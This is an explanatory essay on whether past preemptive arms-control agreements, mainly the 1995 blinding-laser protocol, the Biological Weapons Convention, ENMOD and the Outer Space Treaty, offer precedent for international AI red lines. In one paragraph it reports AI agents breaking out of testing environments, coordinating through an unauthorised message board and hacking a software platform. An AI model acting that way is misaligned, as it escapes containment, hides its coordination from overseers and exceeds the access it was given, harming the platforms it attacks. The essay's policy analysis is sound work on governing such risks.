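# Preemptive arms control as a precedent for AI: blinding lasers, biological weapons and other cases

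## What a preemptive ban is and why it is proposed for AI

A preemptive ban is an agreement by which states prohibit a technology before anyone has built it or used it in war. Few such agreements exist. Debates about AI often mention a 1995 protocol against laser weapons that blind people, which governments adopted when the weapons had barely reached the market. Campaigners for international limits on dangerous AI cite it alongside five other episodes: the Outer Space Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty on environmental modification (ENMOD), the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering, and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. Some of these were not bans, and the last two had nothing to do with weapons, but in each case people accepted a limit before the worst had happened.

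### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

In September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, two civil-society organisations, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. Its signatories urge governments to reach an international agreement on red lines for AI, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former director-general of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons.

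An AI red line is a use or behaviour of AI that states would agree never to allow. A ban on a use, such as mass surveillance, restricts the operator, whose system may still be capable of it, while a ban on a behaviour requires the developer to build a system that will not engage in it even when a user orders it to.

The organisers suggest examples of both prohibited uses and prohibited behaviours, and leave the final choice to scientists and diplomats. The suggested bans on uses cover handing nuclear launch decisions to AI, killing people with weapons that lack meaningful human control, social scoring, generating child sexual abuse material, and manipulating whole populations with persuasion beyond the level of human experts. The suggested bans on behaviours cover systems that help people make weapons of mass destruction, that copy or significantly improve themselves without human authorisation,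 or that nobody can immediately shut down once human control fails. The organisers would also forbid the uncontrolled release of AI agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure.

Courts and regulators usually deal with harm after it occurs. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, makes the campaign's case for acting earlier. It argues that fines and criminal penalties can address some harms but cannot deter a behaviour that ends in an irreversible loss of human control. On this view, developers should have to show beforehand that a system will not cross a red line, much as the operator of a nuclear plant must prove an extremely low probability of failure before switching it on.

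To show that agreement is possible, the organisers list the treaties on nuclear non-proliferation, biological weapons, chemical weapons and landmines, the 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, the Montreal Protocol, a 2005 UN declaration on human cloning, and the High Seas Treaty. The list is respectable evidence that rivals can cooperate. The superpowers negotiated the first two treaties during the Cold War, and inspectors have overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons. The list is much weaker evidence that states can act early, because nuclear weapons, poison gas and landmines had all killed people long before the treaties on them. The cloning declaration did concern something that nobody had credibly done, but it is not legally binding.

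Governments have not agreed on any such set of red lines as of early December 2026, with less than a month left before the deadline. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on unspecified safety guardrails in November, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Nine governments and nine companies signed the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which commits them to common evaluation and incident reporting but prohibits nothing. A UN committee voted 79 to 57 to approve a Russian draft on AI that excludes military uses, according to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026). The Secretary-General has now asked for safeguards within another year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

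### Three meanings of "before"

People who call a treaty "preemptive" can mean rather different things by it.

A limit may come before the technology exists, before it is used in war, or before anyone has proved that it causes harm. In the first case, negotiators have only theory and extrapolation to go on, and they must define in law something nobody has seen. In the second, prototypes or even stockpiles may exist and engineers know roughly what the weapon does, but there is no battlefield record and there are no victims. In the third, the technology is in ordinary use and may be profitable, but its effects on people or the environment are still in question.

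A *preemptive ban* prohibits a technology only before it exists or before it is used in war. A *precautionary limit* restricts something already in use without waiting for proof of harm. A *moratorium* is a temporary halt, meant to last until rules or knowledge catch up, and states can adopt one at any of these stages. Unlike a permanent ban, which stays in force unless the parties leave or change it, a moratorium expires unless they renew it. At the Hague peace conference of 1899, for example, states agreed to stop dropping explosives from balloons for only five years, because delegates expected more accurate balloons soon.

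The six cases fall out as follows.

| Case | Year | What the limit covers | What already existed | Meaning of "before" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty | 1967 | Nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction in orbit or on celestial bodies | Warheads, rockets and satellites, but no known nuclear weapon stationed in orbit | Before use in war |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1972 (in force 1975) | Development, production and stockpiling of biological and toxin weapons | State programmes and stockpiles; Japan had used germ weapons in China | Before widespread use in war; before existence only for agents that nobody had yet engineered |
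| Asilomar conference | 1975 | Certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which scientists splice together from different organisms | The basic technique, a few years old | Before proof of harm |
| ENMOD | 1977 | Hostile use of environmental modification with widespread, long-lasting or severe effects | Cloud seeding, which the United States had used in the Vietnam War; no means of steering hurricanes or setting off earthquakes at will | Before existence, for the most dramatic techniques |
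| Montreal Protocol | 1987 | Production and consumption of chlorofluorocarbons and halons | A large world industry, and an ozone hole whose cause scientists were still establishing | Before proof of harm |
| Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons | 1995 | Use and transfer of laser weapons whose designers intend them to blind permanently | Military lasers for aiming and range-finding; two anti-personnel models on offer to buyers | Before use in war |

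The fourth column has few blanks. Only ENMOD clearly covered techniques that nobody possessed, and even that treaty followed years of American rainmaking over Southeast Asia. No one had put a nuclear weapon into orbit by 1967, but both superpowers had all the components. Asilomar also differs in that scientists rather than governments set the limits, after some of them had called for a moratorium the year before.

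Much the same is true of the AI red lines now under discussion. A ban on AI-generated child abuse material would be an ordinary ban on an existing harm. It is largely too late to ban autonomous weapons before they are used in war. These weapons select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated them. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) describes their growing deployment in Ukraine, Lebanon and elsewhere.

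Deen was reporting on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the body that produced the laser protocol. The CCW is a 1980 framework treaty to which states add protocols on particular weapons. *The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law* lists five: on fragments that X-rays cannot detect, on mines and booby traps, on incendiary weapons, on blinding lasers, and on explosives left behind after wars. States join each protocol separately, and by July 2024 the convention had 127 parties and the laser protocol had 110. Adding a protocol requires consensus, so a single government can block one. At the CCW's review conference in November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates to move towards negotiating a binding instrument on autonomous weapons, with "clear prohibitions and restrictions".

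It is harder to say whether a ban on uncontrollable AI would be preemptive. In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked the software platform Hugging Face. A UN scientific panel described the episode in September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The episode falls well short of a system that spreads across the internet and that nobody can stop, but it has some of the same features, so a treaty against uncontrollable AI would no longer address a purely imaginary danger. If "preemptive" means before use in war, the clearest candidate is probably a ban on letting AI make nuclear launch decisions. The American and Chinese presidents agreed in 2024 that humans should keep control of those decisions.

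### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the difficulty behind all of these cases in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can easily change how it develops, but they do not know what effects it will have. By the time they know, firms, armies and customers have planned around it, and changing it has become slow and expensive.

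The states that signed a moratorium on dropping explosives from balloons in 1899 gave up little, since balloons could hardly hit anything. When the moratorium came up for renewal in 1907, France, Germany and Italy had each made progress in aeronautics and opposed renewing it. In 1911, an Italian airman dropped bombs on Libya.

Poor knowledge of a technology can defeat a proposal to ban it, because opponents can fairly reply that nobody has shown any harm. At the same conference in 1899, the American delegate Alfred Thayer Mahan objected to a ban on gas shells because no one had developed them, so no one could prove them inhumane. Poor knowledge can also lead people to set a ban's limits in the wrong place. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, then released it nine months later, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. A treaty written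 that spring to ban models as capable as GPT-2 would have forbidden systems that turned out to be fairly harmless.

It also makes definitions hard to write. The essay on the OECD's site gives the example of a red line against AI systems that seek power. It is unclear whether this would cover a persuasive answer, or a system that acquires more computing capacity to finish a harmless task. Self-replication is easier to define, because copying is an identifiable act. On this reasoning, the red lines most ready for a treaty are those that name a specific action, though they may not be the most important ones.

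The organisers of the Global Call emphasise the other half of the dilemma. They argue that waiting could leave less room for effective intervention, both technically and politically, while the risk of harm across borders rises. The technical claim seems right, but the political one is more doubtful, because Collingridge's "easy" describes how readily people can alter a technology, not whether governments want to. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) forecasts the opposite, that rapid progress on global rules may become politically feasible only in a crisis. If so, politicians have the least reason to adopt limits in the years when limits would be technically easiest to impose. A past case in which states acted early would therefore be valuable evidence that a disaster is not always necessary.

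### The argument from precedent

Campaigners seldom spell out how the old treaties are supposed to support a new one. The reasoning needs three premises:

1. States have agreed such limits in advance.
2. The limits held because of the agreement.
3. What made them hold is present in AI, or governments can supply it.

If all three are true, there is good reason to think that states could agree on limits for AI in advance and that the limits would work. If any one is false, the precedents are much weaker evidence for this, though an AI treaty might still be a good idea for other reasons.

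Whether states have agreed such limits in advance depends on what "in advance" means, and its meanings are easy to confuse. The Montreal Protocol is a fair example of governments restricting a product before the science was complete, but it does not show that they can forbid a machine nobody has built. The limits at Asilomar were agreed by scientists, so they are not evidence about what states will do.

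It is hard to show that limits on a weapon held because of an agreement. If states sign a ban and the weapon never appears, the ban may have stopped them, or they may have seen little military advantage in the weapon over the alternatives they already had, and signed because signing required them to give up nothing they wanted. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, three years before the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature, so the convention can hardly explain that decision. It may still have made the decision harder to reverse, because later officials could point to a legal obligation when someone proposed starting again. Crediting a treaty with restraint requires some evidence of what governments would have done without it. It also requires knowing that they complied, which the Soviet Union secretly did not.

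The third premise applies the argument to AI, and much depends on the phrase "or can supply". AI is a dual-use technology, with both civilian and military uses, and armies and companies expect a great deal from it, so nobody can make it unattractive by decree. But governments could at least try to build verification, the means by which parties check that others are keeping an agreement. In September 2026, leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which asks UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds.

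Neither the United States nor China has signed. That same week, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that the two countries did agree at their September summit to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. By November the plan had grown to include an exchange of testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Under this plan, each government learns only what the other chooses to tell it, whereas inspections like those for chemical weapons would require both to open their laboratories.

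## Military value: blinding lasers, weather modification and nuclear weapons in orbit

Sceptics of preemptive bans argue that the bans on blinding lasers, weather modification and nuclear weapons in orbit held because governments expected little military value from them. If the sceptics are right, the agreements restrained nobody, and the second premise of the argument from precedent fails. Their explanation can be tested by looking at what governments spent on each weapon before renouncing it and what they kept doing where the treaties still allowed it.

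### The campaign against blinding lasers

Armies have used lasers since the 1960s to measure the distance to a target, and later to mark it for guided bombs. The eye concentrates light by a factor of at least 100,000 when focusing it on the retina, according to *Blinding laser weapons*, a question-and-answer paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). A laser pulse too weak to harm skin can therefore destroy the centre of a person's vision. In the mid-1970s, American companies began developing weapons that could do this (Peters, 1996, *Blinding Laser Weapons*).

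In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare the use of lasers against people illegal. Louise Doswald-Beck, an ICRC lawyer who took part in the later negotiations, writes in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996) that a few governments interested in the weapons objected, and most of the others thought such weapons were science fiction. The conference only asked states to take care when developing new weapons. Sweden then raised the matter at the UN General Assembly two years running and met the same indifference. In a 1988 opinion, republished by the ICRC as *United States, Memorandum of Law*, US Army lawyers noted that only a very small minority of nations had raised lasers at the conference that produced the CCW, and concluded that blinding an enemy soldier with a laser was lawful.

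The ICRC held four expert meetings on blinding lasers between 1989 and 1991. At the first, experts discussed whether anyone was likely to manufacture the weapons and whether they would really blind people. The second covered the technology and the medicine. At the third, experts compared blindness with other war injuries, because opponents of regulation argued that a soldier was better off blind than dead. At the fourth, 37 officials from 22 countries discussed the law. They disagreed about whether existing rules already prohibited blinding, but most favoured a new protocol to the CCW.

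This persuaded few governments. The ICRC had no victims of laser weapons to show them, so the cover of its 1994 brochure, *Blinding Weapons: Gas 1918...Lasers 1990s?*, pictured soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. Doctors', veterans' and blind people's organisations joined the campaign. By May 1995, the ICRC was arguing that existing law already forbade blinding as a method of warfare (Carnahan, *Unnecessary Suffering, the Red Cross and Tactical Laser Weapons*, 1996).

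The CCW's first review conference, due that autumn, was supposed to be about landmines, and Sweden had to press hard to get lasers considered. At a preparatory meeting in January 1995, 25 countries supported a laser protocol and only the United States opposed it, but decisions required consensus, so the United States could block the protocol alone.

In the spring of 1995 the Chinese company Norinco advertised a "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair in South-East Asia, promising in a leaflet that it would "injure or dizzy" the eyes of enemy soldiers. The US Army was about to buy the Laser Countermeasure System, which fitted on an M16 rifle. Its official purpose was to find and disable enemy optics, but it could permanently blind a person up to a kilometre away. Doswald-Beck recalls that this news discouraged campaigners at first, but it helped them because ministries could no longer treat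 blinding lasers as a distant problem.

In May the campaign group Human Rights Watch published details of ten American laser programmes, and in July 51 members of Congress wrote to the Pentagon in favour of a ban. The army kept buying while the Pentagon reviewed its position, and on 31 August it signed a $16.8 million contract for 75 of the rifle-mounted lasers. The next day Defense Secretary William Perry announced that the United States would prohibit lasers "specifically designed" to blind permanently and would support negotiations. His deputy cancelled the programme on 5 October, and the conference adopted the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons on 13 October.

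### What the protocol prohibits

Article 1 forbids the use of laser weapons specifically designed to permanently blind the naked eye, or an eye behind ordinary glasses or contact lenses. Parties also may not transfer such weapons to anyone. The word "specifically" nearly created a large loophole. French delegates understood it to mean "exclusively", which would have let a manufacturer escape the ban by giving the weapon a second purpose. At the ICRC's urging, negotiators spelled out that the ban applies whether blinding is the weapon's only combat function or one of several.

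The next two articles cover all other military lasers. Armed forces must take feasible precautions, including training, to avoid blinding people with them. Blinding someone incidentally during legitimate use, which includes attacks on optical equipment, is not a breach. Britain and the United States had insisted on this kind of protection because they feared that soldiers who used rangefinders would be charged with war crimes.

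The exception for optical equipment makes sense for cameras, where a laser destroys a sensor, but much less for binoculars, where the beam passes through the lenses without damaging them and blinds the user. Doswald-Beck argues that nobody could call this blinding incidental, so the exception cannot cover it. Peters, who attended the conference for Human Rights Watch, sees the provision as a significant exemption for weapons that in practice target the eye.

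Article 4 of the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons defines blindness as eyesight worse than 20/200 on an eye chart, meaning that a person cannot see at 20 feet what someone with normal sight can see at 200. A specialist told delegates that this test measures blur, whereas lasers destroy patches of the retina. The delegates kept the number because it was the only internationally recognised one. One delegation also said its weapons designers needed it.

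Parties may still research, develop, produce and stockpile blinding lasers. Ten states wanted to ban production as well, but four replied that this would require verification, which the conference had no time to negotiate. Austria proposed that parties at least consult each other about compliance, but this also failed, mostly for lack of time.

### The record since 1995

The protocol entered into force on 30 July 1998, according to the Acronym Institute's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998). By then the American programme was over and Norinco had apparently withdrawn its laser from sale. In 2015 Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* stated that nobody, not even countries outside the protocol, had produced blinding lasers or used them in armed conflict.

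No army is known to have fought with lasers built to blind, so it is fair to say that the ban came before their use in war. But Britain had put a laser called the Dazzle Sight on warships in the early 1980s, and Doswald-Beck counts it as the only blinding laser that any country deployed. Human Rights Watch reported that American forces took two laser systems, Stingray and Dazer, to the 1991 Gulf War but did not use them. *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now* (Ratnasabapathy, 1995) describes an American soldier in that war who saw a flash from an Iraqi bunker while looking through a rangefinder and lost the sight of an eye. The ICRC called him one of the first victims of a blinding weapon, although an ordinary rangefinder on an Iraqi tank is a likelier cause of such injuries.

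Militaries have continued to develop other lasers. South Korea began deploying one against drones in December 2024, and Britain and Israel have tested their own. William Boothby, a retired British air force lawyer, argues in the Lieber Institute's *The Drone Threat, the Laser Response, and the Law* (2025) that such weapons are very unlikely to breach Article 1, since they are designed to burn through aircraft and are usually pointed at the sky.

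### Why ban blinding and allow killing?

A soldier may lawfully use a laser to burn an enemy to death but may not use one meant only to blind. Just Security's *Is it Really Better to be Dead than Blind?* calls this an anomaly and the ICRC's defence of it insulting to disabled people.

The ICRC pointed out that the law already prohibits weapons that are certain to kill, and that 60 per cent of war casualties survive and fully recover, whereas soldiers blinded by lasers would not recover their sight. It also denied that blinding lasers would save lives. It argued that attackers would still shoot, because they could not tell from a distance whether the beam had worked, and that blinded soldiers would be easier targets. The ICRC therefore expected as many deaths as before and many more blind people.

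The ICRC also answered that blindness leaves people virtually unable to work or live independently. Just Security rightly objects to this claim, and notes that treatments for blindness are improving. But the ICRC did not need the claim, because if armies would have used the lasers alongside rifles, the choice was not between blinding someone and killing him. Peters adds that rifles and similar weapons kill only about a quarter of the people they wound, so even replacing rifles with lasers would have exchanged a risk of death for near-certain blindness.

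A sequel, Just Security's *To Ban New Weapons or Regulate Their Use?*, extends the complaint to bans on particular weapons in general. It argues that such bans fix in law the science and emotions of one moment, and that states would do better to judge every weapon by its effects. Its most striking example comes from 1991, when American tanks fitted with ploughs lawfully buried Iraqi soldiers alive in their trenches. Tear gas might have driven the soldiers out, but the law forbids its use in combat. The example is a good one, but the history of lasers suggests that judging weapons by their effects can leave their legality in dispute. US Army lawyers and the ICRC applied the same general rule against unnecessary suffering to the same weapon and reached opposite conclusions, a disagreement that a specific ban at least settled.

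### Weather modification

From 1967 to 1972, before ENMOD, American aircraft flew about 2,600 sorties to seed clouds over Laos and parts of Vietnam, mostly with silver iodide. The aim was to prolong the monsoon and turn North Vietnam's supply routes to mud. Officials told the Senate in 1974 that rainfall might have risen by up to 30 per cent in limited areas, but they could not measure how much this had slowed supply trucks.

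The Soviet Union proposed a treaty that year, and the superpowers presented identical drafts in 1975. ENMOD opened for signature in 1977. It applies to deliberate manipulation of natural processes, and a factsheet by the ICRC (2026) sets out what makes such manipulation illegal: the purpose must be hostile, the technique must cause destruction, damage or injury to another party, and its effects must be "widespread, long-lasting or severe". Negotiators recorded what they meant by these words in separate "Understandings", which are not part of the treaty:

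- *widespread*: covering several hundred square kilometres;
- *long-lasting*: continuing for months, or roughly a season;
- *severe*: seriously or significantly disrupting or harming human life, natural and economic resources, or other assets.

Meeting any one of these criteria is enough, because the treaty joins them with "or". The treaty still allows states to research and develop the techniques, use them peacefully, and use them against countries that have not joined. An army that seeded clouds over a single valley for a few days and did modest damage would probably stay within the treaty. Burning oil wells, as Iraq did in 1991, arguably falls outside it, because setting the fires is not an attempt to manipulate a natural process.

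ENMOD might not have banned the operation that inspired it. The rainmaking covered a large area and lasted whole seasons, but a muddy road may not count as "destruction, damage or injury". Some governments tried to clarify or remove the thresholds during the original negotiations and again at review conferences, but no consensus was reached, according to the UN disarmament office's page *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use*.

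The parties declared in 1984 that they had faithfully observed the treaty, which cannot have been hard while so few of the techniques existed.

### Nuclear weapons in orbit

Article IV of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids states to put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction into orbit around the Earth, install them on the Moon or other celestial bodies, or station them in space in any other way. It does not forbid conventional weapons in orbit or military satellites. It also does not cover nuclear missiles that pass through space on the way to their targets, since these never enter orbit.

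Both superpowers could accept a ban on nuclear weapons in orbit because such weapons were impractical. A bomb in orbit passes over a given target only at certain times, its owner cannot easily repair it, and an enemy can track it for months. Missiles in silos and submarines were more accurate, cheaper and easier to control. The United States had said in 1962 that it had no plans for orbital bombs, and in 1963 both governments supported a UN resolution against them. Both countries also had satellites to protect. In July 1962 an American nuclear test 400 kilometres above the Pacific had created a belt of radiation that crippled several satellites, including Britain's first.

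The Soviet Union did find a military use for a partial orbit. Its fractional orbital bombardment system would put a warhead into low orbit and bring it down before it completed one circuit. The warhead could then approach the United States from the south, while American warning radars faced north. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara disclosed the tests in November 1967, weeks after the Outer Space Treaty took effect. He said they did not violate the treaty because the warhead would not complete an orbit and there was no sign that the test vehicles carried nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union deployed 18 launchers from 1969 and retired them by 1983. By then American satellites could detect a launch whatever route the warhead took. The 1979 SALT II agreement had also banned such systems by name, and both sides largely observed it although it never entered into force.

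The Outer Space Treaty provides for visits to installations on the Moon but gives nobody the right to inspect satellites. Governments can watch launches and track objects in orbit, but they cannot easily tell what is inside those objects.

This began to matter more in February 2024, when the White House said that Russia was developing an anti-satellite weapon that would violate the treaty. American officials described a nuclear device for use in orbit and said that Russia had not deployed it. President Putin denied any intention of putting nuclear weapons in space. In April 2024 Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution, drafted by the United States and Japan, that reaffirmed the ban; thirteen members voted for it and China abstained. American officials also suspected that Cosmos 2553, a satellite that Russia had launched in 2022 into an unusual orbit with high radiation, was testing components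 for the weapon. Russia said that the satellite was testing electronics for ordinary purposes. In April 2025 companies that track satellites reported that it had been tumbling and might no longer work. None of this evidence shows that Russia has put a nuclear weapon in orbit.

### How much low military value explains

The sceptics can quote Jan Lodal, a senior Pentagon official, who said in 1995 that blinding lasers were weapons "for which there were no ascertainable military requirements". Peters reports that Perry found little support for blinding among senior officers. Peters also lists practical drawbacks: a laser needs a clear line of sight, smoke and dust weaken it, and the operator may not know whether he has hit anything. By one estimate, the United States had spent more than $400 million on laser weapons by 1995 without fully fielding a single system.

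But the United States would not have spent $400 million on the lasers if it had considered them worthless. American military studies had called them "highly effective force multipliers", and the army planned to buy about 2,500 of the rifle-mounted model for $275 million. The United States probably changed its position because everyone else could have the lasers too. The Marine Corps warned that an enemy with lasers could make it dangerous for marines to look through their own binoculars and rangefinders. The United States had the most optical equipment, so it had the most to lose from a cheap weapon against eyes and was better off if nobody had one. This motive is still self-interest, but it requires an agreement that binds other countries, whereas a country can give up a weapon it is indifferent to without one.

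Stigma also mattered. The army described its rifle-mounted laser as a weapon against optics, which the protocol's final text arguably allows, but the Pentagon cancelled it five weeks after signing the contract. Pressure from Congress and campaigners, just as a conference was meeting on the subject, explains that timing better than the protocol's wording or a sudden discovery that the weapon was useless. The protocol's own effect is harder to see. When an army lawyer suggested in November 1995 that it prohibited only mass blinding, Perry rejected that reading and said he had no intention of developing weapons that American forces could not use. The protocol gave him a standard to cite, but he had announced much the same policy before it existed.

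Low military value almost entirely explains why states accepted ENMOD. The spectacular techniques did not exist, and cloud seeding, which did, had produced disappointing results. Embarrassment over Vietnam helps explain why the superpowers wanted a treaty at all, but its thresholds meant they gave up very little, and no government has had to choose between the treaty and a weapon it badly wanted.

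The orbital ban fits the same explanation for its first decades, though both sides also gained safer satellites from it. The Soviet Union built its system when an orbital path offered a real advantage, kept it just within the treaty's text, and gave it up once the advantage had shrunk. The ban is now less secure because armies depend on satellites far more than they did in 1967. A weapon that could disable hundreds of satellites at once is therefore more attractive to a country that relies on them less than its rivals do. If the American allegations are correct, Russia is considering such a weapon, which the treaty clearly forbids. Unlike the orbital bombs of the 1960s, it would serve a military purpose that missiles aimed at cities cannot.

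## Civilian use and verification: biological weapons, recombinant DNA and the ozone layer

Blinding lasers and bombs in orbit have no civilian use, but the fermenters that vaccine makers need to grow bacteria can also grow anthrax. A limit on a dual-use technology has to allow its civilian uses or replace them, and any use it allows can hide violations. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is a severe test of such a limit, because one of the governments that drafted it later violated it on an enormous scale.

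### Why the United States gave up biological weapons

By the late 1960s the United States had a biological arsenal that seemed to work. In trials over the Pacific, aircraft sprayed germs upwind of boats carrying caged monkeys, and many became infected. According to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology, the programme had only just reached fruition after 25 years when President Nixon ended it. On 25 November 1969 he renounced all biological warfare and confined future work to defences such as immunisation. He extended the ban to toxins the following February, and the United States destroyed its stockpile over the next three years.

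Nixon's stated reason was that the weapons were unpredictable and might start uncontrollable epidemics. Documents published by the National Security Archive show that his administration also wanted to answer public criticism, which the Vietnam War had sharpened. One critic was the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson. He gave Henry Kissinger, a former colleague who had become Nixon's national security adviser, studies arguing that the weapons carried high risks and were of limited use to the United States.

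The United States already had nuclear weapons for destroying cities. A cheap weapon with similar effects would mainly help governments that could not afford nuclear ones, and American research might teach them how to make it. American officials had much the same worry about blinding lasers in 1995. Nixon, however, gave up germ weapons without waiting for a treaty. He evidently thought the United States could do without them whatever its rivals did.

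### A ban defined by purpose

Britain proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone in July 1969. The Soviet Union wanted to ban chemical weapons at the same time. The Americans replied that many states kept chemical weapons to deter others from using them, so a ban on those would take longer. The Soviet government agreed to a separate biological weapons treaty in March 1971, and that August the two superpowers submitted identical drafts, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*. The UN General Assembly endorsed the text by 110 votes to none. France abstained, partly because it considered the international controls inadequate.

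Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention forbids parties to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other ...". It does not list banned agents, so a laboratory may keep a strain of anthrax to test a vaccine even though a government is forbidden to keep that strain for use in a bomb. The article also bans equipment designed to deliver biological agents or toxins in war.

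This wording has lasted well because it covers organisms that nobody had engineered in 1972. But an inspector who finds a tank of bacteria has to work out what its owner intends. The convention sets no permitted quantities and does not mention research.

It also provides no inspectors. The Soviet Union had long refused to let foreigners inspect its territory, and American officials doubted that inspections could find a small hidden programme. They had already decided to disarm, so they saw little to lose by signing. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the Security Council, where the accused may hold a veto. The original British draft would have let the UN Secretary-General investigate alleged attacks, but the superpowers dropped this provision.

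Each government had to vouch for its own compliance, and even an honest one could be wrong. In 1975 a Senate committee disclosed that CIA staff had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin in defiance of Nixon's order.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union signed the convention in April 1972 and soon began expanding its biological weapons programme. In 1973 and 1974 it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially made medicines and vaccines, and some of them did, which made the cover convincing. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, said the whole programme employed about 60,000 people. Its scientists worked on plague, smallpox and anthrax, and used the new methods of genetic engineering to make bacteria resistant to antibiotics. By Alibek's account, one plant in Kazakhstan could have produced 300 tonnes of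 anthrax in less than a year of wartime operation.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States challenged this in 1980 but could not visit the site, and some American scientists, including Meselson, found the Soviet explanation plausible. In 1992 Meselson led a team to the city. They mapped where the victims had been and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. Livestock had died along the same line up to 50 kilometres away.

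The decisive evidence about the wider programme came from people inside it. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described its work. New Paradigms Forum's *Biosecurity, Biological Weapons Nonproliferation, and Their Future* recounts that after the Cold War ended, President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet Union had kept its offensive programme going throughout. He did so in 1992, and that September Russia agreed to exchange visits with Britain and the United States. The visits petered out within a few years, and the Russian military never let visitors into its own laboratories. The United States still accuses Russia of having an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

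The Soviet Union had as many reasons as the United States to rely on nuclear weapons, yet its leaders wanted biological ones as well, so low military value does not explain this case. Alibek recalled that he and his colleagues believed the Americans were secretly developing them too. Inspections might have exposed the Soviet programme, and might also have allowed the United States to prove that it had stopped its own.

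### The failure of the verification protocol

The parties began exchanging annual data on their laboratories in 1987, but could not check what others declared. In 1994 they set up a group to negotiate a legally binding protocol. By 2001 its chairman had produced a text of about 210 pages. It would have required governments to declare their biodefence laboratories and certain other facilities, accept short visits to them, and admit investigators if another party accused them of a breach.

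The United States rejected the text in July 2001. It argued that the visits would not catch a determined cheat but would expose defence secrets and drug companies' confidential methods. That December it tried to end the negotiating group's mandate, and the talks have never resumed. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (*Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024) contrast the BWC with the nuclear and chemical treaties, whose agencies have inspectors, and conclude that the lack of verification has undermined the BWC.

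The objection that cheating is hard to detect has some merit. Some specialists now doubt that true verification is possible, because an observer cannot immediately tell legitimate research from a covert weapons programme (Fluegel, 2025, *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*).

UN inspections in Iraq suggest that this is too pessimistic, though they also show how much access inspectors would need. After the 1991 Gulf War, the inspectors could go almost anywhere in the country, but they still needed four years to get Iraq to admit that it had made biological weapons. They succeeded largely by tracing Iraq's purchases. It had imported about 39 tonnes of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals needed, and could not account for about 17 tonnes. The 2001 protocol would have given inspectors much weaker powers.

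In September 2001 the *New York Times* reported that the United States, as part of its biodefence work, had secretly built a small germ factory from commercial parts, to learn whether terrorists could do so, and had made a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet. Officials said both projects were defensive, and the projects may well have been. But because the ban was defined by purpose, other countries had to rely on American assurances that the work was allowed.

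### Verification talks in 2026

In 2022 the parties created a working group to strengthen the convention, with compliance and verification among its seven topics. Every decision requires consensus. By the end of the August 2026 session, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of a draft report (CBW Events, *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group*, 2026). Their agreement is provisional, so if the report as a whole fails, no government has to stand by the parts it accepted.

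The remaining disputes are old. The United States has questioned references to "legally-binding" verification. Importing countries want to challenge refusals to sell them biological equipment and materials, while exporters insist on deciding for themselves. CBW Events also reports repeated objections from Iran and Russia. On verification, the draft would mainly set up another working group to develop measures, so even agreement on it would bring inspections only a little closer. The final session opened on 7 December, with five days to finish. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates that the convention still provided no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

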